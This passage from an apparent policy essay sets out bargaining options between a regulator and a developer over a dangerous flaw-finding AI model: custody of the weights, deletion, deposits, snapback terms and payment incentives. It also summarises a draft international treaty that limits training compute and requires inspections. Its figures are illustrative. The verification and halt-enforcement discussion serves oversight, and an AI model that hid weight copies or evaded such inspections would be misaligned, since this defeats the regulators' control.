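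Patell and Guest, who discuss escrow between states, point out another weakness. A third party holds assets as security for a promise, but a powerful state could take its assets back by force. A domestic regulator is more likely to use an emergency law to make the custodian hand over its share. A custodian abroad would be harder to compel, and if it wiped its share at the first sign of seizure, the regulator could not open the vault without the developer.

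### Hold rivals to the same stop

If a rule binding rivals lowers p from 0.4 to 0.1, deletion costs the developer 5 instead of 35, and any payment from 5 to 20 is acceptable to both sides. The assurance makes the option to restore the model less valuable because the developer is less likely to need it.

If the regulator loses 10 to enforcement and political trouble under the rule, as in the earlier example, it can pay at most 10 for the deletion. The two sides then gain a combined 5, compared with 13 from custody. On these figures, the regulator should prefer custody unless it wants the rule for rivals anyway.

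The calculation treats the model as insurance against a rival's capability. A developer that fears attacks on its customers welcomes a reduction in that threat. But a developer that hoped to sell protection from those attacks loses business if the rule works, so it won't see the rule as much of an assurance.

The rule doesn't need to be permanent, because a developer that could rebuild its model in six months mainly needs six months' warning before the rule ends.

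Scher and colleagues offer the most complete design for binding rivals in different countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because such research would let people build dangerous models below the limits.

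The treaty limits computing because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 calculations, but it does not try to recall models whose weights are already public. If a developer deleted its flaw-finding model, the treaty would make it harder for rivals to build better ones, but attackers would still have GLM-5.3.

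The inspection rules have a serious gap because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Any country could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the governing council would have to approve it unanimously, and those two countries would be its first members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes against it. The draft partly makes up for the gap by encouraging both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies. If the agencies found a violation, the treaty would allow sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

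Enforcing such a treaty could also get harder with time. In Gan's model, two countries can halt together and freeze the gap in ability between them, but both keep adding chips. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster. It would need 12 months if it cheated from the start of the halt, 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began after two years. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, so inspections have to become more intensive, until they cost more than the halt is worth.

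With Gan's illustrative figures, the halt lasts about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If the follower has as many chips as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the halt never becomes worthwhile at the original monitoring cost. Matching safety research on both sides makes the halt more valuable and, in one example, extends it to about 25 months. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040.

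In this model, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses much more than it could have gained. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. That level of inspection may be enough for a government that trusts its rival to calculate carefully, but it is too low for one that fears a single success would be catastrophic.

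Such a treaty is unlikely soon. After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thinks his country leads by at least a year and that China wants to stop its progress. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, suggested the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries can manage. A regulator negotiating with one company today can promise at most a domestic rule, so a developer that mainly fears Chinese rivals has good reason to prefer custody.

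### Exchange in stages

Splitting a deal into small steps limits what each side can lose at once, but each step needs to be checked before the next, and both sides need a way to reverse the deal. For example, the developer could withdraw its model while the regulator introduces a rule for rivals. After an evaluator confirms the withdrawal, the weights go into custody and the rule takes effect for a year. If the regulator drops the rule, a snapback term returns the weights to the developer. If the developer has kept a secret copy, the suspension resumes and the developer repays any compensation. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had a snapback on one side only.

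Snapback deters cheating only if the injured side would use it. Gan also tests a version of the model in which racing from the start of a halt carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made racing less dangerous. But the halt stops being worth its monitoring cost in the eleventh month, so the agreement can hold for only about four months in between. A developer that calls its own model too dangerous to run has a similar problem, because the regulator may doubt that the developer would switch it back on.

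Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their treaty. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important systems. They would test ways to monitor chips before the limits took effect.

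The two governments have taken a few such early steps. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither explained how this would work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

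A deletion can't be automatically reversed, so a deposit has to take the place of a snapback. The regulator could leave money with a third party, which would pay it to the developer if the regulator broke its promise. Patell and Guest warn that the date for returning the deposit is hard to choose, because a government could wait until it got the money back and then break its word. The third party could address this by holding the money until the developer has had time to rebuild the model.

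The size of the deposit is also hard to set, because the regulator's potential gain from breaking its promise may grow over time. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time. They also suggest pledging an asset that the owner can still use, such as AI chips kept in another country and accessed remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the owner broke the agreement. A developer could place some of its chips with a custodian on similar terms, as security against keeping a secret copy.

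### Attach conditions to the assurance

A regulator may refuse to make a permanent promise but agree to one that lasts until a stated condition changes. The promise could include regular reviews, list the events that would reopen the deal, and end if inspectors find a hidden copy. These terms make the promise easier to give. They can also make it more believable, because the regulator has less reason to break a promise it can revise when circumstances change.

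Conditions work best when both sides can measure them. Scher and colleagues suggest their halt might end once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and the world has strong controls on misuse. Governments could argue for years about whether they had met those conditions. For a flaw-finding model, the trigger could be an open-weight model that matches its score on an agreed set of tests, or a confirmed attack by someone with a similar capability.

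A developer must not be able to set off the trigger itself. For example, if a matching open-weight model would release the developer from the deal, the developer could publish one or help someone else publish one. The regulator also shouldn't be the only judge of whether a condition has been met, as Lutnick was in June.

Reviews must come early enough to matter. The draft superintelligence treaty schedules its first review after three years, sooner than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-year cycle. In Gan's main example, the halt would have stopped being worthwhile more than a year before that first review. The treaty's technical body could adjust some limits in the meantime, but the main terms might need a yearly review.

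If an assurance ends whenever inspectors report concealment, a false accusation could end an honest developer's protection. In the earlier example, a statute gave the assurance a 90% chance of lasting four years, and the developer needed at least 70%. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of being falsely accused each year, its chance of four years' protection falls to about 73%, which is still enough. If the error rate is 10%, the chance falls to 59%, and the developer should refuse the deal. Requiring a second, independent inspection with the same error rate to confirm any report of concealment would raise the chance to about 86%.

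The accused side also needs a chance to reply. The draft treaty gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A company might need a little longer to search its storage systems, but the deadline should still be too short for it to move a hidden copy.

### Pay the developer or protect it from lawsuits

When a stop is worth more to the regulator than it costs the developer, the simplest response is to compensate the developer. The regulator can't get deletion this way at p = 0.4, but it can pay for custody, or for deletion once a rule for rivals has lowered p.

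Legal protection can reduce the amount. Customers might sue over losing a tool they had paid for, shareholders might object to the destruction of a valuable asset, and developers that stop together might face antitrust claims. A law could block such lawsuits at little cost to the regulator. It should not block claims over harm the model has already done, because victims would lose compensation to make the deal possible.

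Payments risk rewarding companies for building dangerous capabilities. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) models a similar problem, in which a powerful government suspects a weaker state of building nuclear weapons and can attack, pay the state to disarm, or do nothing. The government doesn't know whether the state has weapons or how much the state wants them.

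The powerful government pays only when it cannot predict for certain what the weaker state will do. If payment were certain, the state could collect it without the expense of building weapons, but the government has no reason to pay a state that it knows is unarmed. This uncertainty lets a state with little interest in weapons imitate one that badly wants them and receive the same payment, even though it would have disarmed without being paid.

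A government in this model is also more likely to offer concessions to the states that worry it most. Benson and Wen give North Korea and Israel as examples. Both kept their nuclear programmes ambiguous, but the United States was far more worried about North Korea and offered it concessions. If AI regulators behaved the same way, developers would have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models were.

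Regulators can avoid part of this problem by testing a model before paying. Testing exposes a developer with nothing to delete, but it doesn't stop a company from building the capability in order to be paid for deleting it. Suppose the regulator offers 18 for every flaw-finding model that a developer deletes, and a company can build one for 6 by training an open-weight model further. The company makes a profit of 12 on each model, and other companies will do the same.

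Something similar happened with climate credits in the 2000s. Under a United Nations scheme, factories making a common refrigerant in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product that is a powerful greenhouse gas. Destroying the gas was cheap and the credits were valuable, so some factories could profit by producing more of it. The scheme accepted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and based their credits on past production. This prevented companies from building new factories just to earn credits, but some existing factories still seem to have adjusted their output to earn more. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

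An AI regulator could likewise pay only for models that existed before it announced the offer, and demand the money back if a developer rebuilt one. It could also limit payment to what the developer had spent, so that developers could not profit by building models just to be paid to delete them. But a developer whose model is worth much more than it cost will refuse such an offer.

The cut-off date is a promise that the regulator may want to break. If a new company builds a similar model next year, the regulator would still gain by paying 18 to avoid an expected loss of 20, and companies can foresee this. A more credible law would pay existing developers once and ban everyone else from building the capability. The regulator could then order a newcomer to stop instead of buying it out.

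### Offer a choice of terms

A regulator that can't tell whether a developer really fears its rivals can offer two deals and see which one it picks. Suppose the regulator plans to pass a rule for rivals anyway. If the developer mainly fears rivals, the rule lowers p from 0.4 to 0.1, and the developer then loses 5 from deletion. If it only claims to fear rivals but hopes to sell its model again, p stays at 0.4 and it still loses 35.

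Both deals start with the model off the market. Under the first, the developer promises to delete the weights when the rule takes effect and leaves a deposit of 10, which it loses if it doesn't delete them. A third party pays the developer 7 after the deletion. Under the second, the weights go into custody and the developer receives 4.

| Developer | Gain from promising deletion | Gain from custody | Better choice |
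|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fears rivals | 2 (7 minus 5) | 1 (4 minus 3) | Deletion |
| Hopes to sell the model again | −10 (keeps the model and loses the deposit) | 1 (4 minus 3) | Custody |

The developer that hopes to sell would lose 28 if it kept its promise and deleted. Each developer therefore reveals its motives by choosing what is best for itself. The regulator gains 13 from the first deal and 12 from the second, before counting the cost of the rule.

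The payment for deletion has to be between 6 and 8 for this to work. The developer that fears rivals would choose custody if the payment were below 6, and the regulator would prefer custody if it were above 8. The range is narrow enough that a regulator could easily miss it by misjudging either developer's costs. A small company that sincerely wants to stop may also choose custody because it can't afford the deposit.

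A developer may also hesitate to choose deletion because doing so shows the regulator that the developer would lose little by giving up the model. The regulator might then lower its offer or demand more next time, so it should commit to both deals before the developer chooses.

### A worked negotiation

This example combines several of these responses, again with invented figures in millions of dollars. A developer is selling a flaw-finding model that earns it 3 a month, and p is 0.4. The regulator demands that the developer delete every copy within 30 days without compensation. The developer asks for 95, a guarantee that no rival will ever build a similar model, and protection from all lawsuits. The developer set its price as if it were certain to need the model, and nobody could provide the guarantee.

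**Interim suspension.** The regulator drops its deadline and suspends public sales for 60 days. It gives the developer a written list of the tests that alarmed it. Anthropic received no such list in June. Hospitals, banks and software companies on an approved list keep their access. The developer loses most of its sales and the regulator loses about 1.7 a month from the risk of theft, so both want to settle. They spend two weeks testing the model together.

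**Custody.** The developer still refuses to delete the model but agrees to lock it in a vault. The vault must also hold the base model, because further training could restore the flaw-finding skill. The developer, the regulator and a custodian in another country each hold a share of the key, and any two can open the vault. The custodian runs the model for approved defenders. In a listed emergency, the custodian and the developer can reopen the vault within two days without the regulator's consent. Any other use requires that consent.

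The regulator and the developer agree on a payment of 5. Custody costs the developer 3, so it ends up 2 better off than if it had stored the weights itself. The regulator gains 11.

**The test for deletion.** The two sides can't agree on deletion yet, so they agree on how to decide in a year. Keeping the weights for another year will cost the developer 5 for storage and 3 for custody, so the net cost of deleting them will be 100p − 8. Deletion will save the regulator the remaining expected loss of 4. Both can gain from deletion if p has fallen below 0.12, because the regulator's saving will then exceed the developer's net cost. Nobody can measure p directly, so they choose in advance what evidence to use.

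| Evidence after a year | Cost of deletion to the developer | Value of deletion to the regulator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model does equally well on the agreed tests | Depends on demand | Almost nothing | Return the weights |
| No rival has matched it, and defenders rarely used it (p about 0.1) | 2 | 4 | Delete, for a payment of 2 to 4 |
| Defenders used it often, or a rival has a secret equivalent (p about 0.4) | 32 | 4 | Keep it in custody for another year |

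In the first result, the regulator gives back a dangerous model because, once attackers can download an equally good one, keeping this model locked up mostly hurts defenders. The regulator can make the second result more likely by passing a rule for rivals and helping companies repair their software during the year.

If the talks fail, the suspension lapses after 60 days unless a court extends it. The regulator can then sue for deletion, with an even chance of winning and legal costs of 5 for each side. The developer can expect 12.5 from the lawsuit and the regulator 5. Custody would leave them with 32 and 16 even without a payment, so both have a strong reason to resume talks before a judge decides. If they don't and the regulator loses, the model goes back on sale. The regulator can then only help defenders use it to repair their software before attackers get something similar.
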